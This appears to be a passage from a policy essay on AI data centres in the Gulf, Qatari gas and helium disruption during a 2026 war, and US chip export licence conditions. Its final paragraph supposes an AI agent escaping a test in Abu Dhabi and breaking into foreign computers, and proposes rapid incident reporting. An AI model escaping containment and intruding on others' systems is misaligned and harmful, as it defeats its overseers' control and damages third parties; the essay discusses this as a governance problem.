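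Spreading the chips across more sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also make them harder to guard, inspect and use together for one large training run. Keeping military data apart from everyone else's seems wise, because if an army and a bank share a building, an enemy has a reason to attack the bank's computers.

Democracies can also use Gulf money to build at home, as France plans to do. In February 2025 the UAE agreed to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in a French AI campus of up to one gigawatt. The site is hard for Iranian drones to reach, and French courts and inspectors have authority over it. But the French grid has to supply the power, and slow permits and scarce electricity are much of the reason American companies went to the Gulf.

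### Gas and helium

The war also disrupted AI supply by cutting Qatar's gas exports. Qatar stopped making liquefied natural gas (LNG) in early March, and missiles struck its plant at Ras Laffan on 18 March. The damage cut the country's LNG capacity by 17%, possibly for up to five years, according to *Helium under pressure* by QFC, a state body that promotes Qatar as a financial centre. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept much of the remaining LNG from reaching customers.

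Taiwan bought about a third of its LNG from Qatar. It generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas, so Qatari gas supplied roughly a seventh of its power. Taiwanese chipmakers evidently kept producing, since TSMC still earned most of the world's foundry revenue that spring. But a longer blockade, or one that also cut off other suppliers, could have threatened chip production by reducing the electricity supply.

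Qatar's LNG exports have recovered slowly. In September, The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that some deliveries to Asia and Europe would stay suspended into early December. By 10 November, tankers were loading about half as much as before the war (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026). As of 8 December, Qatar's state energy company was buying more LNG from the United States (Euronews, *QatarEnergy steps up US LNG purchases amid Hormuz crisis*, 2026).

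Helium supplies fell along with gas supplies because Qatar extracts the two together, and helium prices rose quickly, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). By QFC's figures, the lasting damage at Ras Laffan affects only about 14% of Qatar's helium exports. Most of the loss should therefore end when the plant and the strait return to normal, but a smaller part could last for years.

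Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and Wang reports that a temporary Chinese export ban disrupted trade. The United States had less to fall back on because, according to St. John, it finished selling its federal helium system to a private company, Messer, in 2024. The world was still short of helium in October, even after East Asian chipmakers had switched to American supplies (CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026)).

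### Why conditions are easier to enforce than with China

The Gulf states can't make advanced AI chips, and only American companies can sell them enough. A full five-gigawatt campus would need about 2.5 million current-generation chips, and the 35,000 that the United States licensed for G42 in November 2025 are less than 2% of that. An Emirati official who let a Chinese company use a few thousand chips would risk losing access to the rest. China, by contrast, already does without the best American chips and can respond to a new restriction by withholding rare earths.

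The United States also has better access to data centres in the Gulf than in China. American companies' employees are due to run many of the Gulf machines, whereas putting American inspectors in Chinese data centres would require a treaty. Washington can license chips in batches and check how each batch was used before licensing the next. The threat to withhold licences weakens once the chips arrive, because installed chips work for years without further permission. Washington would therefore get more from setting strict conditions early, while most of the campus is unbuilt.

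The UAE has some leverage over the United States because it hosts American troops and has promised to invest heavily in American industry. A president may therefore decide that a small violation isn't worth a quarrel. Publishing the conditions would make violations harder to ignore quietly, since Congress and the press would know what G42 had promised.

Washington could also use the licences for AI security in the stricter sense. The published licence conditions don't cover accidents, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test in Abu Dhabi and breaks into computers abroad. A future licence could require the operator to warn both governments within hours, and the United States could hold back the next shipment if the operator didn't. American officials have to negotiate with Beijing for the same warning, with no guarantee of receiving it.
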